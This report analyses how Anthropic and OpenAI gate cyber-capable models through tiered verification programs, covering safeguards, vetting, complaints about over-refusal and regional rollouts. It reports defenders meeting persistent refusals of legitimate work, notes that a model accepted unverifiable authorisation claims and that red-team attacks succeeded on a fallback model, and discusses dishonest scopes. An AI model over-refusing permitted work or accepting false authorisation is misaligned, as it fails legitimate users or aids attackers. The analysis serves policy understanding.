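The gap between Fable and Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science is 0.7 percentage points. Because the two versions are the same model, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The safeguards therefore reduce performance very little on this kind of scientific work, and a researcher outside the restricted fields has little reason to apply for Mythos.

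The other three rows show what the model can do without Fable's safeguards, but not how much of that ability a Fable user can reach, which someone would need to know to judge the safeguards. A very low Fable score on the cybersecurity tests would be good evidence that the blocks work.

The gap was larger for the previous pair on another test. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The smaller gap in November was on a different test, Terminal-Bench-Science, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards improved.

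### OpenAI's three levels for GPT-5.5

OpenAI introduced three levels of access for GPT-5.5 in May 2026. Everyone got the model with standard safeguards. Members of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's program for verified defenders, got the same model with fewer blocks on security work. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

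OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how answers differ by access level. In the first example, a user asks for a program that demonstrates a published software flaw. A security team might need such a program to check that a repair works. At the default level, the system flags the request, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the model writes the program and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

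The user then asks the model to test that program against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to check whether the user's own systems are exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the live test and reports that it worked on a test service. The published request gives no evidence that the user owned the website. At this level of access, OpenAI relies on approving the right customers and monitoring what they do.

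Trusted Access still blocked stealing credentials, spreading malware, hiding inside a network, and attacking other people's systems. OpenAI said it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so an organisation that had met no refusals would have gained little from the higher level.

### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber

In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red is for authorised attacks, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development.

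A system outside the model may block a risky request, or the model itself may refuse it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that Blue removes the outside blocks, though some can still appear, according to OpenAI's current guidance. Blue doesn't retrain the model, so the model's own refusals remain. To reduce those refusals, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and offered it only through Red.

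OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue does very poorly by this measure, which OpenAI based on requests that belong in Red. A fairer test of Blue would use the everyday defensive tasks it is meant for. The measure also counts how often a model responds, not how well it does the work. On an OpenAI test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

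Newer models have made the tiers more complicated. OpenAI now sets safeguards separately for each combination of model and tier.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
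| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

A Blue member therefore has to choose between OpenAI's newest general models with standard safeguards and older ones that refuse less. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue members access to Astra with fewer refusals. It may be cautious because of Astra's test results. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after the model reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety testing.

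GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, has the tightest restriction, and approval for Red isn't enough to use it. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited it to a small number of customers because of concern that misuse could make cyberattacks much more powerful. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This should reduce accidental testing of systems outside that scope, but it offers less protection against a user who sets a dishonest scope.

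### The three tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's program for security professionals had one level of access until October 6, 2026, when the company introduced three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the tasks allowed at each level.

| Tier | Permitted work | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building tools to detect attacks, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers |
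| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is offensive |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |

The tiers depend more on the task than on the customer's importance. A power company that wants to analyse malware on its office computers needs only Defense Access. It would need Specialized Access to run a trial attack on the systems that control the grid. Anthropic says that operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier.

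The boundary between Defense Access and Red Team Access is probably the hardest to apply. Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", which means ranking suspected flaws and confirming that they are real. Exploit development requires Red Team Access. But exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to confirm it, so a defender may reach the limit of Defense Access during routine work.

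Some activities are banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Even a team with permission to attack a power grid can't use Claude to damage one. Approval also doesn't change the biology safeguards, which Anthropic relaxes through a separate program for life scientists.

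Every tier of Anthropic's program includes Mythos 5.2, and the tier determines which tasks the safeguards allow. OpenAI instead reserves its specialised cyber models for its Red tier. A small security team doing purely defensive work can therefore use Anthropic's most capable model, but not OpenAI's most capable cyber model.

Both companies also limit whom the work may serve. An approved organisation may use the relaxed safeguards for its own security, but that approval doesn't automatically cover work for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each client service, and accepts services in which the approved organisation's staff run the model and clients see only reviewed results. It doesn't yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves. OpenAI bars the use of Daybreak in customer-facing work, and refers companies to a partner program if they want to offer Daybreak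 to customers.

### Can a provider tell what a user intends?

Two people can send the same request for an exploit, one to test a repair and the other to break in. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, goes further, arguing that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit for it. If that were true, a provider could not safely let users find flaws while blocking them from writing exploits.

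The Firefox tests don't support this stronger claim, because Claude Opus 4.6 could almost never exploit the flaws it had found. A provider can therefore reduce the danger without knowing users' intentions, by blocking exploit building while allowing the search for flaws. The simpler objection is still correct, since the wording of a request for an exploit seldom shows what the exploit is for.

Asking the user doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest user will claim to have permission. The ban on requests with stated malicious intent catches only users who admit to that intent. A provider also can't rely on the model to reject false claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

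Providers mainly respond by considering more than the request itself. OpenAI says wider access depends on greater confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. The tiers put this into practice by checking applicants first and monitoring them afterwards. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

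This works better than guessing intentions from the wording, but it has limits. An approved employee can turn dishonest, and a criminal can steal an approved account. Identity checks also exclude some honest people. O'Shei worries about independent maintainers of open-source software, who lack corporate security budgets but will still receive reports of all the flaws that other people's AI tools find. Both companies now accept individuals at their lower tiers, which partly addresses this concern, but individuals still can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red.

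### Complaints about over-blocking

Defenders complain that the safeguards stop them from doing their jobs. In August, Axios reported that many were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI admits that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and says that approved researchers using GPT-5.5-Cyber still met persistent refusals. It presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as the remedy.

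Ordinary programmers have complained too. When Fable 5 returned to service in July, users insisted that Anthropic had made it less intelligent, according to paddo. An outside benchmarking group found that the model had not changed, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Either way, users get worse work than they expected, but clear notice of each switch would at least let them know which model they are judging.

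Switching to a fallback model is meant to prevent misuse, but it may leave an honest user with a model that is easier to attack. paddo also points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack worked on the fallback model. Providers that use fallback and customers running agents should both test the weaker model in the same conditions as the main one.

Anthropic argues that the alternative was a longer wait for the whole model. This is reasonable for most customers, who got a much better model with occasional interruptions. It is less persuasive for security teams, because most of the blocks affect the work they wanted the model for. The verification programs exist largely to solve this problem, and Anthropic has also revised its biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

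Anthropic warns that even after approval, members of its program may still have permitted work refused or blocked. OpenAI lists several possible causes of such interruptions for Daybreak members, including requests too ambiguous to complete safely, and asks members to report blocks on clearly defensive work. An approved team should test the model on a sample of its real tasks, with the tier and settings it plans to use, before promising a client or an employer a result.

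## Registering and vetting applicants

Anthropic and OpenAI allow only approved users to do riskier security work with their models. Depending on the model, an applicant waits for an invitation from the developer, applies to the developer, or fills out a form run by the cloud company that sells the model.

### Invitations, applications and cloud forms

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, worked mainly by invitation. Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) called it a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. On June 2 Anthropic added 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The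 same article cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. New partners first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the Australian trade publication IDM.

Anthropic said it would give priority in later rounds to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. Outsiders could guess whom it might choose next, but most had no application form to fill out. Axios reports that organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic. Lobbying favours companies with existing connections, whether or not they have the most to protect.

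The Cyber Verification Program took open applications almost from the start. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) dates its launch to mid-April, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with new classifiers that block risky security requests. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) notes that the program relaxed safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models, while access to Mythos remained under Glasswing. Mythos joined the program on October 6, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the current three tiers.

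OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, also takes applications. OpenAI has separate routes for individuals, companies and governments.

Microsoft runs the application form under its Limited Access policy, as it did for OpenAI's computer-use-preview. For cyber access, the model's developer now usually decides whom to approve, even when a cloud company sells the model. A customer who wants relaxed safeguards for Claude on Microsoft Foundry links its Azure account to Anthropic's Verification Portal, runs a command that proves it administers the account, and then applies to Anthropic. Customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds do much the same, although Amazon Bedrock is mostly closed to the program because it doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, customers who use Daybreak through Bedrock still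 need OpenAI's approval.

Leaving the decision to the developer seems safer, because an applicant whom the developer has refused can't simply try a reseller.

| Route | Who starts the process | Who decides | What an applicant can learn beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic | The kinds of organisation it favours |
| Cyber Verification Program | The applicant | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | The evidence each tier requires |
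| Daybreak Access | The applicant | OpenAI | Broad factors, but no list of evidence |
| Microsoft's form for computer-use-preview | The applicant | Microsoft | That eligibility criteria exist |

### Applying to the Cyber Verification Program

By December 2026, Anthropic accepted applications from anyone with a paid Claude plan, a Claude Console account (used for the API) with billing set up, or a linked cloud account. Each organisation submits one application, which must come from an owner of its Claude account or, if it uses Claude Console, an admin. A security engineer whose work is blocked may therefore have to ask someone else to apply.

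The applicant first chooses to verify as an individual or a business. An individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. A business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Individuals can get only Defense Access, the lowest tier, and their approval covers nobody else.

The applicant then describes its security work, attests to a set of security controls, supplies any evidence its tier requires, and accepts the terms. It can't edit or withdraw the application afterwards.

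A company's Claude account and its Claude Console account count as separate organisations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other, so it is easy to apply from the wrong one. An approval email from September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the relaxed safeguards to the uses the applicant described. A description that leaves out part of a team's work could therefore cause trouble later, even if the team passes the review.

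van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes going through the process in September, shortly before the tiers arrived. He is a security researcher who blogs in German, and he applied after a classifier interrupted his work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He proved his identity with a photo ID, answered a few questions about his work, and listed public evidence, including his blog and public profiles. Anthropic's Safeguards team then reviewed everything. He advises applicants to describe their work so that others can follow it, and to cite evidence that anyone can check.

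Under the December guidance, applicants for Defense Access need only pass the identity or business check, describe their work, provide the security attestation and accept the terms. Claims Journal reported in October that researchers applying for this tier needed a record of reported vulnerabilities, but the December guidance does not list that condition for individual researchers. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model, so a passport and an honest description of the work may be enough to get access to it, though only for the tasks that Defense Access permits.

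### Evidence for Red Team Access

Red Team Access requires more proof, and the proof depends on the type of applicant. Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

| Applicant | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organisation's security program; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; one proof of the team's skill |
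| Testing firm with outside recognition | One of these in the firm's own name: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm without any of those | A business registered for a year or more; a public description of the tests it sells; two or more staff who hold certificates in offensive security; proof of a job done in the past year, such as a client reference or a redacted test report |
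| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, but without proof of a security program |

A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, and a CVE credit names whoever found the flaw. FIRST is an international association of incident response teams. An in-house team can prove its organisation's security program with, for example, a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 (an international information security standard) or a bug bounty program that has, for at least a year, paid outsiders who report flaws. It can prove its skill with certifications, published research or a redacted report of an internal test. Teams at critical infrastructure operators also need their listing in a sector registry.

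For a testing firm, one recent CVE credit replaces all four items that a smaller firm without recognition has to collect. This is generous, because a credit might rest on a single good find, but it gives a new firm a way in that doesn't depend on its age or headcount. The firm could use the public version of Claude to look for a flaw that would earn the credit.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, a certification directory or an issuer's page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, although a firm's own website is accepted for some items. The name on each document must match the organisation or person being verified. These rules make forgery harder, but they can also delay an honest applicant who submits a broken link or a document in a former surname.

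### Waiting times and refusals

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues. On the big cloud platforms, access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval, so a team with a deadline would need to allow time for both the review and this delay.

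Anthropic's targets for deciding applications have changed as the program grew. In July, when there was one level of access and no Mythos, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* promised a decision within two business days. The target rose to seven business days at the October relaunch, before Anthropic set separate targets. Some early decisions were much faster. One applicant, who writes AppSec Santa, applied at noon one day in spring while investigating a worm that targeted AI coding tools, and was approved at 3:27 that afternoon.

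A refused applicant keeps the generally available models and can apply again after seven days. In October, Anthropic published five factors that affect eligibility:

- **The nature of the work.** An organisation whose main business isn't defensive may not qualify.
- **Verification.** Anthropic has to be able to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
- **The legal and regulatory environment.** Anthropic considers whether the capabilities could leak to others, or whether someone could force the organisation to share its access.
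- **The final customer.** Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on the capabilities or use them for something else.
- **The tier.** Requirements rise with the level of access.

The factor about military customers is not a ban, and the evidence list has a separate row for government red teams. The factor could still disadvantage a testing firm with lawful defence ministry contracts. The December guidance no longer includes the five factors. Anthropic may well still apply them, but applicants now have to infer them from the evidence requirements.

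Anthropic has also changed what it offers applicants who think it wrongly declined them. In its July guidance, it said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and linked to an appeal form. The October and December versions don't mention an appeal form, and in the December version Anthropic recommends reapplying with stronger evidence. Reapplying helps an applicant who forgot a certificate, but does little for one refused because of its country or customers, which are unlikely to change quickly.

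### The US government's part in Specialized Access

An applicant for Specialized Access, the tier for testing critical infrastructure, must show that it is authorized to test such systems and explain which tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. A team that already has Red Team Access should find this explanation easier, because it can cite work that the safeguards blocked.

Anthropic reviews every applicant for this tier in depth "in collaboration with the US government". Its guidance doesn't name the agency involved, describe what officials check, or explain whether they can veto an applicant. The government might know about threats or foreign ownership that a company couldn't discover alone, and a mistake in this tier could affect a whole country's electricity. But a European bank that wants to test its own payment systems must accept a review involving a foreign government.

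Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the tier without requiring reapproval for the models available in October. It had chosen these organisations before it published any criteria, whereas new applicants had to make a detailed case. Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, both in the United States and abroad.

### How OpenAI vets applicants

OpenAI makes individuals secure their accounts before it checks who they are. According to OpenAI's guidance, an individual who wants Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, needs an eligible paid plan and must be at least 18. The steps are as follows:

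1. Open the setup checklist from the account that will use Daybreak.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security and register at least two sign-in methods, including a physical security key.
3. Save the recovery keys and sign in again.
4. Complete the identity check.
5. Choose which security key to use for Daybreak.
6. Check the result.

Finishing every step doesn't guarantee approval. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as the required key, so an applicant may have to buy a physical key before OpenAI will look at their ID.

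When a company applies, any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Persona, an identity verification company, may then email the company's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then carries out "internal eligibility and suitability checks" and announces its decision. To ask about Daybreak Red, the higher tier, an owner of the company's account contacts its OpenAI account representative. The onboarding guide gives no target time for either tier.

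OpenAI may ask about a company's security capabilities and the work it plans to do. It evaluates identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. OpenAI's June guidance, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, listed the same factors, so the criteria did not become more specific when Blue and Red arrived. The last factor may favour well-known organisations, which can more easily show that their work helps others.

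An individual who is refused can try again if the verification system offers another attempt. If the account remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy may stop criminals from learning how to pass, but it also means honest applicants aren't told what they got wrong.

OpenAI's own checks have failed too. After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, it removed Blue access from some individuals, apologised and told them to reapply. It did not promise to restore their access, so people could lose it through no fault of their own.

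### An example: a four-person testing firm

Suppose a firm called Northgate Testing has three penetration testers and an office manager. It has been in business for 14 months and has no accreditation. It wants Claude to help write exploits during tests its clients have ordered. This use requires Red Team Access.

Northgate uses a Claude Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so the firm has to open a Claude Console account or move to an Enterprise plan. Its director applies from that account with a company email address and chooses business verification. One tester has a CVE credit, but it is three years old and in his own name, so the firm can't use it and has to meet all four requirements for smaller firms.

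| Requirement | What Northgate submits | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Registration at least a year old | A link to its entry in the public company register | The firm trades under a name that isn't on the register |
| Public information about its services | A page on its website | The page is offline or asks visitors to log in |
| Two certified testers | Links to the certificates on the issuer's site | One of the two leaves, or a certificate shows a former surname |
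| Proof of recent work | A client reference from the last 12 months | Client contracts forbid disclosure, or the last suitable job is too old |

The certification requirement is the one Northgate could most easily stop meeting, because it has exactly two certified testers and either could resign before the review ends. A team that started its business six months ago would fail the first requirement however good its work was, and would need a recent CVE credit or an accreditation to qualify sooner. Northgate must also attest to security controls that include background checks and company-controlled devices. A small firm whose testers use their own laptops might not have these controls.

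If all goes well, Northgate could have Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks or more. But Anthropic's approval at first covers only the firm's own systems and independent work such as bug bounties. Testing clients' systems, which is Northgate's whole business, requires a second application for a managed service. The firm has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also has to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. The second application adds about a week. If Northgate starts work for clients before then, Anthropic can remove it from the program.

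At the target speeds, the firm would wait about three weeks before its first paid test with Claude if it registered the service after getting Red Team Access. The firm would be wise not to promise a client an earlier test.

Northgate could apply to OpenAI for Blue, but to ask about Red it would have to contact an account representative, and a customer that small may not have one. OpenAI lets Daybreak members test other people's systems with explicit permission, yet its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services". A paid penetration test fits both descriptions. Northgate should get a written answer on whether such tests are allowed before using Daybreak for clients, or apply to OpenAI's partner program, which accepts managed services in which trained staff do the work and clients receive the outcome.

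### What verification can and cannot prove

An identity check links an account to a real person or registered business. The evidence required for Red Team Access also shows that an organisation has done security work that others have recognised. Both make applications harder to fake. A criminal could steal a passport photo in a minute, but would need much longer to build a testing firm that has been registered for a year and has two certified testers and a satisfied client.

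None of this proves what the applicant will do next. An offensive security certificate shows that its holder can break into computers, a skill that would make a dishonest user more dangerous. An in-house team confirms that someone with authority approves every test in advance, but most of those tests haven't happened when it applies, so Anthropic can't check them.

An applicant's past conduct is useful evidence. Someone who has spent years reporting security flaws to software owners has probably had many chances to exploit them instead. A professional with a public reputation also risks their career by misusing the model, and police would know whom to investigate first if an attack came from their account. Verification probably reduces misuse more by deterring it than by identifying bad intentions.

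Claude refused to tell AppSec Santa's author how the worm stole login tokens and where it sent them, but gave him a detailed technical answer to essentially the same question after he was approved. The request was no safer than it had been that morning, but Anthropic now knew who was asking and why. The review took at most three and a half hours, which was enough time to check his published work but hardly enough to investigate his character. That seems acceptable for defensive research with Opus 4.7, but the longer Red Team review is easier to defend for Mythos and live attacks.

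### Should AI companies choose the defenders?

During Glasswing's first months, a water company could not look up how to qualify for access to Mythos. Anthropic estimated that the model's abilities would be widely available within about a year. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, said Mythos was available only to "those hand-selected by Anthropic". He wrote after the new safeguards had interrupted his work in April, and noted that AI agents greatly speed up red teams' work. Testers without access therefore risked falling behind both attackers and approved competitors.

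Approval has commercial value beyond access to the model. AppSec Santa lists announcements from May in which one company called itself the first email security vendor verified under Anthropic's program, and another called itself the first data security company accepted. When customers treat approval as a mark of quality, a company that is refused loses a selling point as well as access to the model. According to Axios, selective access also lets AI companies profit from their most capable models while keeping the models' hacking capabilities with defenders.

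Deciding which hospitals and power stations can prepare first also raises a problem of legitimacy, because it is close to a public decision but voters didn't choose the people making it. An American developer is likely to know American companies best, while a smaller country might prefer its own cybersecurity agency to have the model. Anthropic admitted NATO and the EU agency in June, which partly addresses this concern, but the company still made the choice. Neither company's guidance offers applicants an appeal to an outside body.

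Two approved applicants have defended the restrictions. Van de Meer thinks it is absolutely right that such help isn't open to everyone, and would have worried more if Anthropic had imposed no block. AppSec Santa's author also called the block "the right call". Their support deserves some weight because the safeguards had interrupted their legitimate work. But both are established researchers with public records, and the process works best for applicants like them.

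A more practical defence of the closed list is speed. Building a fair application process takes time, and choosing well-known companies let defenders start work at once. Publishing the criteria might also have helped attackers write convincing applications. These were good reasons in April, but they were less convincing by September, when applicants still had no general route to Mythos and Anthropic had been running an open program for its other models for five months.

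OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone can't guarantee access. This is a useful rule against favouritism, but outsiders can't check how OpenAI applies it. OpenAI also says that some individuals may have Red access "as an exception", although individuals can't apply for it.

The criteria that Anthropic published from October onward addressed much of the complaint about secrecy. A small firm can now see which requirements it doesn't meet before deciding whether to apply. An independent researcher can apply for Mythos without knowing anyone at Anthropic. The required evidence is also hard to fake quickly, which suggests that publishing the criteria has done little harm to security. OpenAI could probably publish a similar list without much risk.

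The complaint about appeals is as strong as it was in April. Anthropic and OpenAI still review their own decisions, and Anthropic's guidance no longer includes an appeal form or a list of reasons for refusal. An outside reviewer would matter most when a company refuses an applicant because of the applicant's customers or the country it works in, since those are political judgements that better evidence won't change. A reviewer would add little when paperwork is missing, because applicants can fix that themselves.

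## Choosing the countries and cloud regions

An applicant can meet every requirement for approval and still lack access because of their location. Providers and governments limit access by geography in four ways, which are easy to confuse.

| Limit | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | Where the model runs | Mythos Preview on Amazon's cloud, in Virginia only |
| Country | Where the user is | OpenAI's Operator, at first in the United States only |
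| Nationality | The user's citizenship, wherever they are | The US order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Ownership | Who controls the customer | Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies |

Suppose a French engineer works in Singapore for a payments company that is 60% owned by a firm headquartered in Shenzhen. Her team runs Claude in a Virginia data centre, which meets a limit on cloud regions, and she passes the country test because Anthropic sells Claude in Singapore. But Anthropic would refuse to serve her employer because of its majority owner. If she moved to a German-owned bank in Singapore, she would pass the ownership test too. The June order would still have excluded her because she isn't American, even if she worked from an office in California.

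### One region on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers AI models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was available from April 7 in one region, US East (N. Virginia), to an allow-list of organisations. AWS account teams contacted the organisations on the list.

AWS did not explain why it chose a single region, or why it chose Virginia. With one region, a provider needs to set aside chips for the model in only one place, which helps when chips are scarce. The provider also knows where customers' data goes, which matters when the model reads source code with unrepaired flaws. However, a European bank that must keep its data in Europe might be unable to use the service.

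The third consideration is the security of the model's weights, which thieves could steal from any data centre that holds a copy. Leicht's essay *Cut Off* argues that this risk will make developers wary of hosting models abroad, because many countries haven't started thinking about how to secure their data centres.

Hosting a model in a single cloud region doesn't restrict where an approved customer's staff can use it. An engineer in Tokyo can use a model hosted in Virginia over the internet. The three Azure regions for computer-use-preview didn't restrict users' locations either. A provider that wants to keep a model's users inside one country therefore needs a separate rule about where users are, and a way to check it.

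### Agents that reach Europe late

OpenAI launched its browser agent, Operator, on January 23, 2025 for US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI said it was starting small for "a safe and iterative rollout" that would let it learn from users. At the launch, chief executive Sam Altman said other countries would follow soon but Europe would "take a while". Davies (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches first AI agent ‘Operator’* that Altman didn't explain why.

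The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reports that by February 21 OpenAI's Operator had reached Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others. The European Union, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein got it on March 13, seven weeks after the US launch.

Later agents followed a similar pattern.

| Product | First release | Release in Europe |
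|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025, US | UK by February 21, EU on March 13, 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland left out at launch |
| Computer use in Codex | April 2026 | EEA, UK and Switzerland in June 2026 |
| Gemini Tasks | Six countries at first | Not available by December 3, 2026 |

The Decoder reported that European access to ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, was still "in preparation" at launch. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) said computer use would reach EU and UK users "soon" and gave no reason for the delay.

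Google has kept Europe waiting longer. Its agent Gemini Spark can use a subscriber's saved passwords and logged-in accounts to do tasks on the web. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) says that Google expanded Spark to more than 160 countries in July but excluded the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, and gave no reason. Europeans paid the same subscription prices without getting the feature.

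On December 3, Google extended Gemini Tasks, as the agent is now called, to 184 more markets, again without Europe. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, reports that Google vice-president Josh Woodward credited new Gemini models for the expansion and hoped to enable Europe next. Simons infers that Europe's absence is "ostensibly" due to privacy regulations. Engadget's *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* also attributes the absence of a related Google product to the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and says such tools must keep user data within the bloc. This overstates the law, which allows transfers abroad under conditions.

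Privacy law probably plays some part. When computer use in Codex reached Europe, OpenAI left the agent's memory of past work off by default there, according to a changelog entry quoted in *Now in Europe*, a thread on its developer forum. This looks like an adjustment to European rules or expectations. But Britain kept most of the EU's privacy law after Brexit, and OpenAI still released Operator there three weeks before the EU. A year later, OpenAI included Britain among the places where computer use in Codex was delayed. No single law explains both decisions, or why Google left out Nigeria.

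Competition law may also explain why Google doesn't sell its agent in Europe. Apple said it would not launch its rebuilt Siri in the EU with iOS 27 because the European Commission wanted rival assistants to get the same system access. A settlement with the Commission requires Google to let rival assistants on Android reach comparable functionality by July 2027. The Next Web points out that rivals in Europe can't be measured against an agent Google doesn't sell there. This would give Google a motive to wait, but nobody has shown that it acted on that motive.

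### How Glasswing spread abroad

A delay of a few weeks in getting a browser agent is an inconvenience. Exclusion from Mythos Preview was more serious. Its launch partners in April were almost all American, and countries without access feared attacks that the model could have helped them prepare for.

German central bankers objected within weeks. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quotes Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel, who wanted all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions". Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, was more worried about security. In Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026), he argued that European banks needed the model to protect themselves from AI-powered attacks. He urged EU authorities to ask either Anthropic or the Trump administration for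 it, evidently because he thought Washington might have a say in the decision.

Anthropic was planning to give European and British banks access to Mythos after some checks, according to three people cited in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Three weeks later, those banks were still waiting. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body chaired by the governor of the Bank of England, on the threats the model posed to banks. A briefing could help regulators plan, but banks would still need access to the model to search their own code for flaws with it.

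Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow* quotes Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, who confirmed that Anthropic had also explained the technical details to European Commission officials. But the Commission wanted European banks and companies to be able to test their defences with the model. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it had tried for weeks to get access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

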